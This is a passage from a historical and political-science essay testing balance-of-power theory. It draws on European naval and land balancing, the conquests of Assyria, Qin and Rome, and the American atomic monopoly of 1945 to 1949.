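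Army size is a crude measure because it misses much of what made French armies so effective in 1805, such as their speed and the way they lived off the land. The study also shows only that alliances formed. The coalition that lost at Austerlitz and the one that won at Leipzig both count as balancing, so the results support the second premise and part of the third but are little evidence of whether joint strength was enough. Still, every bid to dominate Europe since 1495, from Habsburg Spain's to Nazi Germany's, eventually failed, and a coalition had some part in each failure.

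Levy and Thompson doubt that this pattern would hold elsewhere. They attribute it to arrangements peculiar to Europe and the oceans over these five centuries.

### Why navies cause less alarm

At sea the pattern was almost the reverse. *Balancing on Land and at Sea* (Levy and Thompson 2010) examined how the great powers behaved towards the leading naval power over the same five centuries. As that power's share of naval strength grew, fewer and smaller coalitions formed against it. Great powers also allied with it more often, and in larger groups, than against it.

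In a passage reproduced in American Power's *Do States Ally Against the Leading Global Power?* (2010), Levy and Thompson argue that large armies threaten what states care about most, their territory and their form of government. A large army can cross a border, depose the ruler and stay, whereas a navy can ruin a country's trade but cannot govern its capital, and maritime powers have usually kept small armies. The leading sea power has also tended to be the leading economy, so other states have reasons to want its markets, its loans and its help against a dangerous neighbour. The passage quotes Norman Angell, who wondered in 1915 "why the world does not fear British 'marinism' and does fear German militarism" and answered that sea power did not encroach on other people's political freedom.

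Angell was writing in wartime Britain, and many people in India or China would have disagreed. The study counts only alliances among great powers, so it leaves out the states that European navies threatened most. The British fleet carried the troops who fought China in the Opium Wars, and it protected the sea route that British rule in India depended on.

The land and sea findings also overlap, because the same alliance can count in both. When England and the Dutch allied with the Emperor against Louis XIV, they were balancing against the leading land power, while the Emperor was allying with the leading sea powers. Most of the coalitions against Napoleon fit the same pattern. Some states that seem to have been attracted to sea power may therefore have joined these alliances out of fear of France. The two motives cannot be fully separated, because Britain was the leading naval power for about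 half of the five centuries and spent much of that time opposing whichever state was strongest on the continent.

States might also have declined to challenge the leading navy because they expected to lose. If so, the lack of coalitions shows that its power was hard to resist, not that other states were content with it. The few coalitions that did form against British sea power are the best evidence on this point.

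During the American War of Independence, France, Spain and the Dutch Republic went to war with Britain between 1778 and 1780. In 1779 a combined French and Spanish fleet of 66 large warships entered the English Channel, where Britain had about 40. The fleet went home without a battle because of sickness, delays and poor planning, an example of how coalitions waste their strength. But in 1781 a French fleet kept the Royal Navy from rescuing the British army at Yorktown, and Britain lost the colonies. France had no land war to pay for at the time, and Britain had no major ally on the continent that could have started one.

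The second League of Armed Neutrality was less successful than the first, which northern states had formed in 1780 to protect their merchant shipping. According to CIMSEC, a forum for writing on maritime security, Denmark sought to revive the league because Britain had seized Danish convoys. Russia, Sweden and Prussia joined. Britain depended on the Baltic for naval supplies and treated the league as a threat. In April 1801 a British fleet attacked the Danes at Copenhagen. The tsar, the league's most powerful backer, had been murdered a few days earlier, and the league soon fell apart.

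Napoleon's Continental System is harder to classify. By the end of 1807 most of Europe had agreed to close its ports to British goods. The leading sea power nominally faced one of the largest coalitions in history, though many members had joined because a French army had beaten them or might do so. Smuggling was widespread, and when Russia reopened its ports to neutral shipping, France, the land power, went to war with it.

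### Britain after 1815

Britain came out of these wars with no equal at sea. *The Congress of Vienna and British Offshore Balancing Strategy* (Mariners' Museum, 2024) describes how the peace settlement gave Britain colonies that served as markets and as naval bases along its sea routes, while four great powers balanced each other on the continent. Britain could then stay out of most European disputes and step in only if one state threatened to dominate the rest.

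The best-known measure of British naval policy came late, in 1889, when the Naval Defence Act committed the government to a two-power standard. This meant a battle fleet at least as strong as the next two combined, which were then the French and Russian fleets. Britain already met this standard in total tonnage. Paul Kennedy's *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987) gives it 650,000 tons of warships in 1880, against 471,000 for France and Russia together. The table uses Kennedy's figures for eight powers: Britain, France, Russia, Germany, Austria-Hungary, Italy, the United States and Japan.

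| Britain's share | 1880 | 1900 | 1914 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warship tonnage of the eight powers | 42% | 35% | 33% |
| Soldiers and sailors of the eight powers | 14% | 16% | 11% |
| World manufacturing output | 22.9% | 18.5% | 13.6% (1913) |

In 1880 the other seven powers together had 58 per cent of the tonnage, so Britain was in much the same position as the leader with 40 units facing others with 60. A standard based on matching two rivals might not protect it against four or five. Britain was protected because so many rivals were unlikely to unite against it. France and Germany were enemies, Austria and Russia were rivals in the Balkans, and all four had to spend heavily on their armies, so Britain's lead at sea depended partly on the balance of power on land.

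Britain's industrial lead was short-lived. Britain made about a fifth of the world's manufactured goods in 1860 and nearly 23 per cent in 1880, when the United States made 14.7 per cent. By 1900 the United States was ahead. Tonnage also overstates Britain's naval strength towards the end of the period, because it counts old ships along with new ones. By 1912 the Admiralty had stopped measuring its fleet against those of two other powers and was aiming for 60 per cent more modern battleships than Germany.

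Britain was never close to dominant on land. In 1830 it had about 140,000 soldiers and sailors, against 259,000 for France and 826,000 for Russia. If armies are what alarm other states, Russia should have worried Europe more than Britain did, and sometimes it did. But Rendall (2006), in *Defensive realism and the Concert of Europe*, finds that Russia passed up a chance to bid for hegemony in 1815 and another to topple the Ottoman Empire in 1829. Rendall attributes this both to the balance of power and to Russia's own restraint. When Britain fought Russia in the Crimean War of 1854–56, it relied on France for most of the troops.

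Schroeder, whom the Elmans quote, made a similar point about Britain. Its navy, industry and location allowed it to stand apart from Europe, and it "exerted less influence in Europe" as a result. It could do little, for example, in the war over Schleswig and Holstein. In July 1863 the prime minister, Lord Palmerston, warned that anyone who attacked Denmark would have more than Denmark to deal with. Prussia and Austria invaded a few months later. Britain had no army that could stop them and France would not help, so the cabinet let Denmark lose the two duchies.

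Britain was unmatched at sea for most of the century, but no coalition of great powers tested whether its navy could be successfully resisted. France tried to overtake the British navy in quality, and in 1859 launched *Gloire*, the first ocean-going ironclad warship. Britain answered within two years with *Warrior*, which was larger and faster, and then built more ironclads than France could.

Even on the oceans, other states sometimes refused to give way to Britain. Britain wanted to stop the Atlantic slave trade and asked other governments to let the Royal Navy search their merchant ships. In 1850 it sent warships into Brazilian harbours to seize slave ships, and Brazil banned the trade within months. The United States had a far smaller navy, but for decades it refused to let British officers search American ships. It agreed only in 1862, when Lincoln's government was fighting the Confederacy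 and badly wanted Britain to stay neutral.

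## When one state conquered its system: Assyria, Qin and Rome

Theorists developed balance-of-power theory to explain Europe, and most of the evidence for balancing comes from there. In several centuries, one state conquered nearly all its rivals, contrary to Waltz's claim that hegemony had led to balance "through all of the centuries we can contemplate".

In October 2003 a group of political scientists and historians met at Dartmouth College to test the theory on systems outside modern Europe. They published the results in 2007 in the book by Kaufman and colleagues and in an article, *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues 2007).

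### Eight cases outside modern Europe

The eight case studies span 2,800 years. Two are about Rome. The others cover Assyria and its neighbours from 900 to 600 BC, the Greek cities and Persia, ancient India, the Chinese states before 221 BC, the Americas between 1400 and 1800, and East Asia after 1300, where most of China's neighbours accepted its primacy.

If balancing usually works, most systems should have two or more great powers. Kaufman and colleagues tested separately whether systems had this outcome and whether threatened states balanced. In their cases one state became dominant "over and over again", which is evidence against the theory, but the threatened states might still have balanced and lost.

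They counted an action as balancing only if it aimed to check the state that could dominate the whole system. A small kingdom that called in a distant empire against a hostile neighbour therefore counted as bandwagoning with the empire, even if the neighbour was the more immediate danger. The rule is strict but fair, since a system stays balanced only if states put such local quarrels aside.

The book concludes that evidence from outside Europe contradicts much of what scholars usually believe about the balance of power. Threatened states did sometimes balance, but this did not reliably stop the strongest one. The editors also counted, decade by decade, how often a much larger set of systems had been balanced. The total of about 7,500 years is longer than recorded history because it adds together systems that existed at the same time in different regions. Balanced and unbalanced distributions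 of power were about equally common.

An even split can occur even if balancing rarely fails, because one failure can be followed by centuries of domination. The Chinese states kept some kind of balance for most of the 435 years before 221 BC, and the Han dynasty later ruled a single empire for about four centuries. A count by decades would score these periods as roughly equal, although the balance had broken down only once. The count does show that domination can last for a very long time, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it quickly brings about its own end.

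David Wilkinson has spent decades on similar counts. *The Power Configurations of the Central Civilization/World System in the Eighth Century* (Wilkinson 2022) describes the seven labels he uses, which run from nonpolarity through several kinds of polarity to hegemony and empire. *Power Polarity in the Far Eastern World System 1025 BC-AD 1850* (Wilkinson 1999) applied such labels to East Asia at 25-year intervals and found that none of multipolarity, hegemony or universal empire was its normal condition. According to *The Globalization of the World Systems*, systems do not simply become more centralised as they age.

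One objection to the 2007 study is that Assyria, Qin and Rome are famous because they conquered their rivals, so any study that includes all three will find a lot of conquest. This weakens the case studies somewhat, but it weakens the wider count less. It also does little to defend Waltz's claim, which was about all state systems, so a few clear exceptions are enough to refute it.

Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's *The End of Balance-of-Power Theory?* (2009) argued that the evidence did not justify so sweeping a verdict. Nexon's *The Balance of Power in the Balance* (2009) reviewed the book with three others and mostly sided with its editors, but allowed that a weak version of the theory might survive. As Nexon explained in Duck of Minerva's *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (2009), the difficulty is that the weak version keeps Waltz's account of how states are pushed to behave but gives up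 his predictions about what happens to the system. It could therefore be consistent with everything in the rest of this section.

### Assyria

Assyria was a kingdom on the upper Tigris, in what is now northern Iraq. In 853 BC its king, Shalmaneser III, marched into Syria and fought an alliance of about a dozen rulers, led by Hadadezer of Damascus, at Qarqar on the river Orontes. According to Shalmaneser's inscription, Damascus, Hamath and Israel alone brought 40,000 foot soldiers. In it he claimed a crushing victory, but he had to fight the same alliance again in 849, 848 and 845.

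The alliance broke up when Hadadezer died. A usurper, Hazael, took power in Damascus and was soon at war with Israel. When Shalmaneser besieged Damascus in 841, Israel's new king, Jehu, paid him tribute instead of helping Hazael. The coalition had checked the strongest state in the region for about twelve years before it ended through conflict among its members rather than defeat by Assyria.

Even then Assyria did not take over Syria. Its kings usually collected tribute and withdrew, and they had to return when the tribute stopped. A revolt in the 820s weakened the monarchy, and Urartu, a kingdom in the mountains to the north, became a serious rival. By the early eighth century some Assyrian governors were powerful enough to put up inscriptions that left out the king's name.

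Tiglath-Pileser III seized the Assyrian throne in 745 BC. He divided large provinces into smaller ones so that no governor could easily challenge him, and he enlarged the standing army, partly with soldiers from conquered peoples. He annexed many defeated kingdoms instead of taxing them from a distance, and moved large numbers of their inhabitants to other parts of the empire. Historians once credited him with nearly all of these changes, but some had probably begun earlier.

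Tiglath-Pileser's neighbours resisted him. The north Syrian city of Arpad allied with Urartu, but he defeated Urartu's army in 743 and took Arpad after a long siege. In about 734 Damascus and Israel attacked Judah, the small kingdom around Jerusalem, probably to force it into an alliance against Assyria. According to the Bible, Ahaz, the king of Judah, sent Tiglath-Pileser silver and gold from the temple and asked him for rescue. By 732 the Assyrians had annexed Damascus and much of Israel.

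Under the rule that Kaufman and colleagues use, Ahaz was bandwagoning with the potential hegemon, Assyria. His choice is understandable, because the armies outside Jerusalem belonged to Damascus and Israel. Kaufman and colleagues also note that distance makes such choices tempting, since a state may align with a strong but distant power against a weaker neighbor, and so remove an obstacle in the strong power's path. Judah kept its king but became an Assyrian vassal.

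Later coalitions did no better. Elam, in what is now south-western Iran, supported repeated Babylonian revolts. In 691 BC a large army from Elam, Babylonia and the Zagros mountains fought the Assyrians at Halule on the Tigris. Both sides seem to have claimed success, but two years later the Assyrian king Sennacherib captured Babylon and destroyed much of it. His successors invaded Egypt in 671 and sacked the Elamite capital, Susa, in the 640s.

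Wilkinson (2004), in *The Power Configuration Sequence of the Central World System, 1500-700 BC*, argues that the European model of the balance of power fits the order in which different distributions of power followed one another in the Near East in these centuries, but does not explain the changes between them. The alliance against Assyria at Qarqar, for example, looks like a European coalition, but the model does little to explain why Assyria, which needed decades to extract tribute from Damascus in the ninth century, could annex it in the eighth.

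### Qin and the vertical alliances

For about three centuries the Chinese states balanced fairly well. Hui's *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics* (2004) dates the start of their system to 656 BC, when the northern state of Qi organised an alliance against Chu, a southern power that was pushing into the central plain. Jin checked Chu again in 632. Wu captured Chu's capital in 506, but Qin helped drive Wu out, and Wu's neighbour Yue conquered it in 473. In the fourth century Wei attacked Zhao and then Han, and Qi intervened and defeated it both times. To someone comparing these 300 years with Europe from 1495 to 1815, it would not have been obvious which system would end in a single empire.

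Qin, on the western edge of the system, seemed an unlikely conqueror. Between 419 and 385 BC it lost a large area west of the Yellow River to Wei. In 356 its minister Shang Yang, who had earlier worked for a minister in Wei, began reforms, many of them modelled on Wei's.

Shang Yang's reforms in Qin removed the nobility from government and replaced it with officials appointed on merit. Through a hierarchy of prefectures, counties, townships and villages, the court registered, taxed and conscripted individual households. Registered men received land, which gave them a reason to farm more of it. One estimate that Hui cites puts the state's share at nearly two-thirds of a household's output. Soldiers could win land, rank and servants by killing enemies, and faced torture or death for deserting. When his patron died in 338 BC, the next ruler had Shang Yang executed but kept his system.

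Hui's count of wars shows the difference this made. From 656 to 357 BC, Qin started 11 of the 161 wars that involved a great power. From 356 to 221 BC, it started 51 of 95 and won 47 of those 51.

Other states responded with an alliance in only eight of these 51 wars. They knew that they could, because diplomats had been promoting *hezong*, or "vertical" alliances, since the 330s and 320s among the states that lay in a rough north–south line to Qin's east. Qin answered with *lianheng*, or "horizontal" alliances, which were separate deals with individual states. Qin defeated or dissolved five of the eight vertical alliances that fought it. The other three beat Qin, but not badly enough to stop its rise.

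One reason was that the others were attacking each other. The six states that might have combined against Qin (Chu, Han, Qi, Wei, Yan and Zhao) fought among themselves in 27 of the 95 wars. Each hoped to take land from a neighbour and leave the others to resist Qin, and Qin often invaded while they were fighting. In 279 BC it asked Zhao for peace so that it could attack Chu without worrying about its rear. Zhao agreed, and Chu lost the western half of its territory. When Qin turned on Zhao in 262, Chu was too weak to help much.

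It was also unclear for a long time that Qin was the main threat. Qi became the leading state after it defeated Wei in 341, and by Hui's reckoning Qin did not catch up until 288. In 284 an alliance encouraged by Qin crushed Qi. This was successful balancing by most definitions, but it removed the only state that could still match Qin. Qin was unmistakably the greatest danger only after that, and by then Han and Wei had already lost their best troops to it.

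Qin added to the confusion with fraud and bribery. In 312 BC, when Qi and Chu were both stronger than Qin and allied with each other, Qin promised the king of Chu 600 *li* of territory (a *li* was about 0.3 miles) if he would break the alliance. He broke it, and Qin then offered him only six *li*. The furious king attacked Qin without Qi's help, lost, and had to give up 600 *li* of his own territory. In 260 Qin bribed officials in Zhao to have a capable general dismissed, then destroyed his replacement's army. The historian Sima Qian, writing more than a century and a half later, put Zhao's dead at over 400,000. The number is probably far too high, but Qin did have a policy of killing enemy soldiers as well as taking land, so that the states it defeated could not recover for the next war.

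Qin used the same trick to break the last effective vertical alliance. In 247 BC a general from Wei commanded the allied forces and drove Qin back to the Yellow River. Qin paid people at the Wei court to spread a rumour that the general wanted the throne. His king dismissed him, and the alliance collapsed.

By this time Qin held about half the territory in the system. The philosopher Han Fei, who lived through these decades, thought alliances against it had become pointless, because states that kept rescuing their weak neighbours only exhausted themselves. He may have been right by then, though the victory of 247 suggests the outcome stayed open longer than a comparison of territories implies.

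Qin had always taken land in small pieces, starting nearby and using each gain as a base for the next. In 236 it switched to rapid conquest to defeat the other states before they could form another alliance, and it bribed officials to keep those states divided. Han fell in 230, Zhao in 228, Wei in 225, Chu in 223 and Yan in 222. Qi had stayed out of the fighting on the advice of its chief minister, whom Qin was paying. It surrendered in 221.

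### Rome and the Greeks who invited it

In 201 BC the Greek-speaking world had three main kingdoms, all founded by Alexander the Great's generals or their descendants. Philip V ruled Macedon and Antiochus III ruled the Seleucid empire, which stretched from Asia Minor to Iran. Egypt belonged to the Ptolemies, whose king was a small child. According to the Greek historian Polybius, Philip and Antiochus had secretly agreed to divide the child's possessions between them. Antiochus invaded Egyptian-held southern Syria, while Philip attacked cities around the Aegean.

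Rhodes and Pergamum, two medium-sized states in the area, fought Philip at sea but could not be confident of stopping him. They asked Rome for help, as did Athens and Egypt. Rome had just finished a seventeen-year war against Carthage, and when a consul first proposed war against Macedon, the citizens' assembly rejected it by a large majority. The assembly agreed in 200 BC, after the consul warned that Philip might otherwise invade Italy.

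The historian Arthur Eckstein, in his chapter on this crisis for the 2007 book, treats it as a case of balancing among Greeks. Some historians have doubted that the pact between the two kings existed, but Eckstein accepts it and thinks fear of it moved both the Greek envoys and the Roman Senate. On this account, Rhodes and Pergamum acted as threatened states should under the theory. They identified the powers that were growing at everyone's expense and turned to Rome, which was strong enough to stop them but then became a much greater danger than either king.

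In a speech that Polybius reports from 217 BC, Agelaus of Naupactus urged the Greeks to stop fighting each other and watch the "clouds in the west", because whoever won the war between Rome and Carthage would not stop at Italy. Polybius may have shaped much of the speech himself, since he wrote after Rome had come to dominate Greece. Philip V of Macedon did try to balance against Rome by allying with Carthage in 215. Rome countered him with little effort by allying with his Greek enemies, who did most of the fighting.

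Rome had Greek allies in each of its next wars as well. The Aetolians, a league of communities in central Greece, helped it defeat Philip at Cynoscephalae in 197. The Romans then declared the Greeks free and, three years after the battle, took their army home, which must have made the warnings seem exaggerated. The Aetolians felt cheated of their share and invited Antiochus into Greece. This time Philip, Pergamum and Rhodes helped the Romans drive Antiochus out of Asia Minor. Pergamum and Rhodes got much of the land he lost.

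By 168 BC, when Rome destroyed the Macedonian monarchy, it no longer needed such partners. It punished Rhodes for trying to mediate in the war, and took a thousand leading men from the Achaean League to Italy as hostages. One of them was Polybius, who wrote his history to explain how Rome had come to dominate almost the whole known world in less than 53 years.

The Greeks of 201 BC had reason to fear Philip more than Rome, because he was burning towns near them, while Rome was across the sea and had shown no wish to stay. But the case shows that balancing can itself produce a hegemon if states misjudge which power to balance against. It is arguably worse for balance-of-power theory than the Chinese case, since the Chinese states might have survived if they had cooperated more.

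### Making conquests pay

Coalitions failed for reasons that the European record had already suggested, including buck-passing and side payments to individual members. But Louis XIV's opponents had the same problems, and he did not conquer Europe. Kaufman and colleagues attribute much of the difference to administrative capacity, which is a state's ability to govern conquered territory and draw soldiers and taxes from it.

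The earlier example of a leader with 40 units of strength and five rivals with 12 each shows how much this matters. The leader kept half the strength of each state it conquered, and it overtook the remaining states combined after its second conquest. If it had kept all of that strength, it would have been ahead after the first, by 52 to 48. If each conquest had instead added no strength and tied down 6 units as a garrison, the leader would have had only 22 units left after three conquests, and the two surviving states, with 24 between them, could still have beaten it.

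Assyria at first resembled the last case, but moved closer to the others when it replaced tribute with provinces. The government deported farmers and craftsmen to places where it wanted their labour and where they had no local allies to rebel with. Sargon II, one of Tiglath-Pileser's successors, deported about 27,000 people from Samaria, by his own account, and formed a chariot unit from its defeated army. Communications also improved. Karen Radner, a historian of Assyria, estimates that relays of riders could carry a letter about 700 kilometres from the empire's north-western frontier to its heartland in under five days.

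Qin had an advantage because its rivals had also built bureaucracies, with registers, counties and appointed officials. These reforms had helped the rival states survive, but as Hui points out, they also made the states easier to take over whole. This made them worth conquering. A kingdom that ran on personal ties between a ruler and his nobles would have needed a new government after its conquest, whereas in these states Qin could replace the people at the top and turn the existing territories into its own prefectures.

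Rome governed more lightly, at least in Italy. Its Italian allies paid no tribute but had to supply soldiers for its wars, and it gave citizenship to many communities it had defeated. Polybius counts more than 700,000 infantry and 70,000 cavalry among the Romans and allies able to bear arms in 225 BC. At Cannae in 216, Hannibal's army killed about 48,000 Roman and allied soldiers according to Livy, or 70,000 according to Polybius. Several southern allies then joined Hannibal, but most of central Italy stayed loyal, and within four or five years Rome had some 25 legions in service. Philip V of Macedon, by contrast, had to ask for peace after losing about 13,000 men, killed and captured, at Cynoscephalae.

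Philip understood the problem. Around the time of his alliance with Carthage, he wrote to the Thessalian city of Larissa and told it to admit more citizens. He cited the Romans, who gave citizenship even to freed slaves and, he said, had founded colonies in nearly seventy places.

Eckstein's *Mediterranean Anarchy, Interstate War, and the Rise of Rome* (2006) makes this inclusiveness central to its explanation of Rome's success. It argues that Rome was no more warlike than its rivals, since nearly every state in the ancient Mediterranean was aggressive, but was much better at turning outsiders into members. This explanation fits the evidence from the war with Hannibal well, but it is less helpful for Greece and the other overseas provinces, where Rome took tribute and for a long time offered citizenship to very few.

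Rivals could have copied all this, and balance-of-power theory expects them to. Kaufman and colleagues explain that states often don't because the reforms that would strengthen them usually take something from powerful people inside the state, such as nobles who would lose their offices, and these people resist. The other Chinese states had all tried some of Qin's reforms, but when they had the strongest reasons to go further, they had already lost too much land and too many soldiers to do so.

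### Why Europe did not follow China

European states also competed hard for centuries, but none conquered the others as Qin did. Hui argues that this was because, for a long time, they raised armies and money in ways that weakened them. When France invaded Italy in 1494, it and its Habsburg rivals paid others to raise troops and revenue instead of building governments that could tax and conscript their own populations directly.

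| What a state needed for war | Qin after 356 BC | France and the Habsburgs in the sixteenth century |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | Conscripts from its own population | Mercenaries, hired through military contractors |
| Money | Taxes on registered households | Tax farming, and loans against future revenue |
| Officials | Appointment on merit | Sale of offices |

These methods produced large armies quickly, but made each later war harder to pay for. Mercenaries mutinied when their wages were late, lenders took over future taxes, and people who had bought offices used them to recover the price. The sale of offices was also hard to stop, because a king who wanted an office back had to compensate its owner. The strongest states could therefore win battles but seldom had the means to defeat a rival completely or govern what they had taken. Hui quotes the historian Paul Kennedy, who compared France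 and the Habsburgs to "punch-drunk boxers", each too tired to knock the other out.

Revolutionary France broke with this system. It introduced mass conscription, direct administration and promotion on merit, and by 1810 Napoleon had come close to dominating the continent. In Hui's view, he failed partly because these changes came so late and so suddenly. Qin's reforms had looked like a more thorough version of what everyone was doing, so they caused little alarm at first, while the French ones frightened every monarchy in Europe. Napoleon relied on allies for half of the army he took to Russia, and he could not treat defeated states as brutally as Qin had if he wanted their troops the next year. Prussia and Austria were able to rebuild their forces and turn on him, and Britain could subsidize them because it had learned to borrow cheaply from its own public.

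For the final war against Chu, by contrast, Qin is said to have raised 600,000 men from its own territory. Hui points out that France, with about 25 million people, probably had a larger population than all the Warring States together, with about 20 million. The figure of 600,000 deserves some suspicion, because if Qin ruled 12 million people by then, an army of that size would have taken one in twenty of them, counting women and children.

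Hui answers several other criticisms of the comparison. One is that two systems 2,000 years apart differ in so many ways that almost anything might explain the result. She replies that scholars who insisted on closely matched cases could compare little except neighbouring countries. She also rejects three other explanations. China was no easier to conquer, because it too had mountain ranges and large rivers between its states. Ancient weapons did not obviously favour attackers more than early modern artillery did. The Chinese states shared a culture, but so did the countries of western Christendom.

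The answer about geography is the weakest. Napoleon's armies crossed rivers and mountains but never the Channel, and Britain, safe behind it, financed his enemies for twenty years. Qin could reach all its opponents on foot. Hui's account of taxes and armies probably explains why Europe went so long without a serious conqueror better than it explains why Napoleon lost. Hui also sensibly stresses that the outcomes of such contests are open and hard to predict, but this means the theory mostly explains conquests after they have happened.

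### Enemies beyond the frontier

In the terms introduced at the start, the power of Assyria, Qin and Rome was unmatched and eventually irresistible within their systems. It was seldom unresisted, since most of their victims fought them at some stage. All three also had neighbours they could not subdue.

After Qin conquered Qi, its last rival state, in 221 BC, it still faced the peoples of the northern steppe. In 215 BC the First Emperor sent a large army to drive the Xiongnu, a nomadic people, out of the pastures inside the great northern bend of the Yellow River. The army succeeded, and Qin built walls to hold the land. Nicola Di Cosmo's *Ancient China and Its Enemies* (2002) argues that the loss of these pastures helped push the Xiongnu to unite under a strong ruler. In 200 BC they surrounded the founder of the Han dynasty, which had replaced Qin, and for decades afterwards the Han sent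 them silk, grain and princesses to keep the peace.

As Kaufman and colleagues would expect, an expanding empire had helped create a stronger opponent on its border. Something similar probably happened to Assyria. The Medes lived in scattered chiefdoms in the Zagros when Assyrian armies began raiding them for horses. In 612 BC, the Medes helped the Babylonians destroy Nineveh, the Assyrian capital.

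Rome's case is slightly different, because Rome weakened a state that had been holding another back. Antiochus III had forced the king of Parthia, in north-eastern Iran, to submit to him in about 209 BC. After Rome defeated Antiochus, his successors were too weak to keep control of the east, and by 141 BC the Parthians had taken Mesopotamia from them. In 53 BC the Parthians destroyed a Roman army at Carrhae, killing about 20,000 men, according to Plutarch. The emperor Trajan captured their capital in AD 116, but his successor gave up the conquests the next year. Parthia's heartland was much farther from Italy than Macedonia or Syria, and Rome never managed to hold it.

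None of these outsiders saved the states inside the system. The Xiongnu were not yet united when Qin was conquering Zhao and Chu, and Parthia was still a minor kingdom when the Greeks might have used its help. The German historian Ludwig Dehio, whom Kaufman and colleagues cite, thought that outsiders did preserve the balance in Europe, because new powers from the edges, above all Russia and the United States, kept entering to oppose whichever state was strongest at the centre. But Rome was also a new power from the edge when it entered the Greek world to oppose Philip. An outsider can restore a balance or destroy it, and the states that call one in may have no reliable way to know which it will do.

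These neighbours also give defenders of balance-of-power theory a way to dispute the cases. If Rome and Parthia belonged to the same system, Rome never conquered its system, and the distribution of power may even have been closer to bipolar. By Bull and Watson's definition, they shared a system from 53 BC at the latest, because each had to allow for what the other might do. Drawing the system's boundary around the Mediterranean avoids this problem, but if a system ends wherever the conqueror stopped, every large empire has conquered its system.

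Kaufman and colleagues avoid it differently, by asking whether one state dominated most of a system. Rome passes that test unless Parthia is given a lot of weight. The system's boundaries are also uncertain in the crisis of 201 BC. Polybius believed that the affairs of Italy, Africa and Greece had become interwoven only in the previous twenty years, so the Greeks were arguably still learning that they shared a system with Rome when they asked for its help. If so, their mistake is weaker evidence of how states behave in an established system than the Chinese case is.

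Whether Parthia counted as part of Rome's system made little difference to most people under Roman rule. Corinth, for example, could expect no Parthian help when the Romans destroyed it in 146 BC. Armenia could expect help from Parthia because it lay between the two empires and both wanted it. After fighting over it for years, they agreed in AD 63 that a Parthian prince would be its king but the Roman emperor would crown him. Three years later the new king, Tiridates, travelled to Rome, where Nero crowned him.

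## The American nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949

For four years after August 1945, only the United States had the atomic bomb, whereas Assyria, Qin and Rome had beaten their rivals with weapons the rivals also had. The United States also had the world's largest economy and a navy no other state could match. Yet during those years the Soviet Union tightened its control of eastern Europe, blockaded West Berlin and built its own atomic bomb.

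### A small arsenal

American war plans changed often, but the planners always relied on atomic bombing to make up for the weakness of Western armies.

| Year | Atomic weapons | Bombers able to carry them | What planners had in mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 15 in August | No agreed plan |
| 1946 | 9 | 22 early in the year | 196 bombs on 20 cities, to cripple Soviet industry |
| 1947 | 13 | About 23 | 34 bombs on 24 cities, after which the Soviet Union might sue for peace |
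| 1948 | 50 | About 32 in January | Atomic bombing from the fifteenth day of a war, while Western armies retreated |
| 1949 | 170 | More than 120 in January | 133 bombs on 70 cities (the plan called Trojan) |

The stockpile figures come from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*. Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives higher figures, rising from 6 in 1945 to 235 in 1949. Even by that count, the United States had only 11 weapons in 1946, when planners wanted 196.

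Most American atomic bombs were unassembled sets of parts. A team of 39 people needed two days to put one together, and when the Berlin crisis began in March 1948, the only trained team was in the Pacific preparing for a test. Strategic Air Command, which ran the long-range bombers, had six qualified atomic crews in January 1948. Its commander, General George Kenney, thought he needed at least 200 bombs, all delivered at once. Because of secrecy, nobody had told the manufacturer of the new B-45 bomber how big the bomb was, so the plane could not carry it.

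In January 1949 Kenney's successor, Curtis LeMay, ordered a mock attack on Dayton, Ohio, from combat altitude. In 303 simulated bomb runs, crews missed by an average of about 10,000 feet, so most of the targets would have survived.

The Soviet Union seemed far stronger on land. In 1946 American planners credited it with 113 divisions and its satellites with another 84, against 17 for the Western allies. The next year they estimated that it could overrun most of Europe in 45 days. By then the United States had one division left in Europe. Matthew Evangelista's *Stalin's Postwar Army Reappraised* (1982) argues that Western estimates were much too high, because many Soviet divisions were badly under strength and others were busy with occupation duties. But American leaders had to rely on the estimates they had at the time.

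A committee with two officers from each service produced the most careful official study of what the bomb could achieve. *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, 1949) examined the Trojan plan on the generous assumption that every bomb would reach its target. The committee expected the bombing to kill up to 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent, but not to bring about surrender. It thought the bombing would make most Soviet people more willing to fight and would not "seriously" impair the Soviet army's first advance into western Europe, though the army would later run short of fuel. The committee still wanted the United States to be ready to use the bomb early, because nothing else could do so much damage so quickly.

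The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who headed the armed services, accepted the damage estimate but described the psychological conclusions as informed opinion. Soviet experience supports the committee's view. By November 1941 Germany had occupied areas that had produced more than half of Soviet coal and steel, but the Soviet Union fought on. Japan surrendered after two atomic bombs, but it had already lost most of its navy and merchant fleet, and the Soviet Union had just attacked it.

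### Atomic diplomacy

In June 1946 the United States offered, on certain conditions, to give up its nuclear monopoly. Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had chosen as his negotiator, presented the plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic production, starting with the uranium mines, and would send inspectors everywhere. No member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of a state that cheated. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

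The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, wanted states to ban and destroy atomic weapons before discussing controls, and he insisted on keeping the veto. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and stop its own bomb project while the Americans still had bombs. Gromyko's plan would have required the Americans to destroy theirs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building any. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council and it went no further. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb the year before, so he probably would not have agreed to any plan that the Americans would accept.

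Threats, or hints of them, also gained the United States little. Secretary of State James Byrnes hoped the bomb would make Soviet negotiators more accommodating. When the foreign ministers met in London in September 1945, his Soviet counterpart, Vyacheslav Molotov, joked about whether Byrnes had one in his pocket, and conceded almost nothing. David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) concludes that the monopoly probably made Stalin more careful about using force but also less willing to compromise, because he did not want to look frightened.

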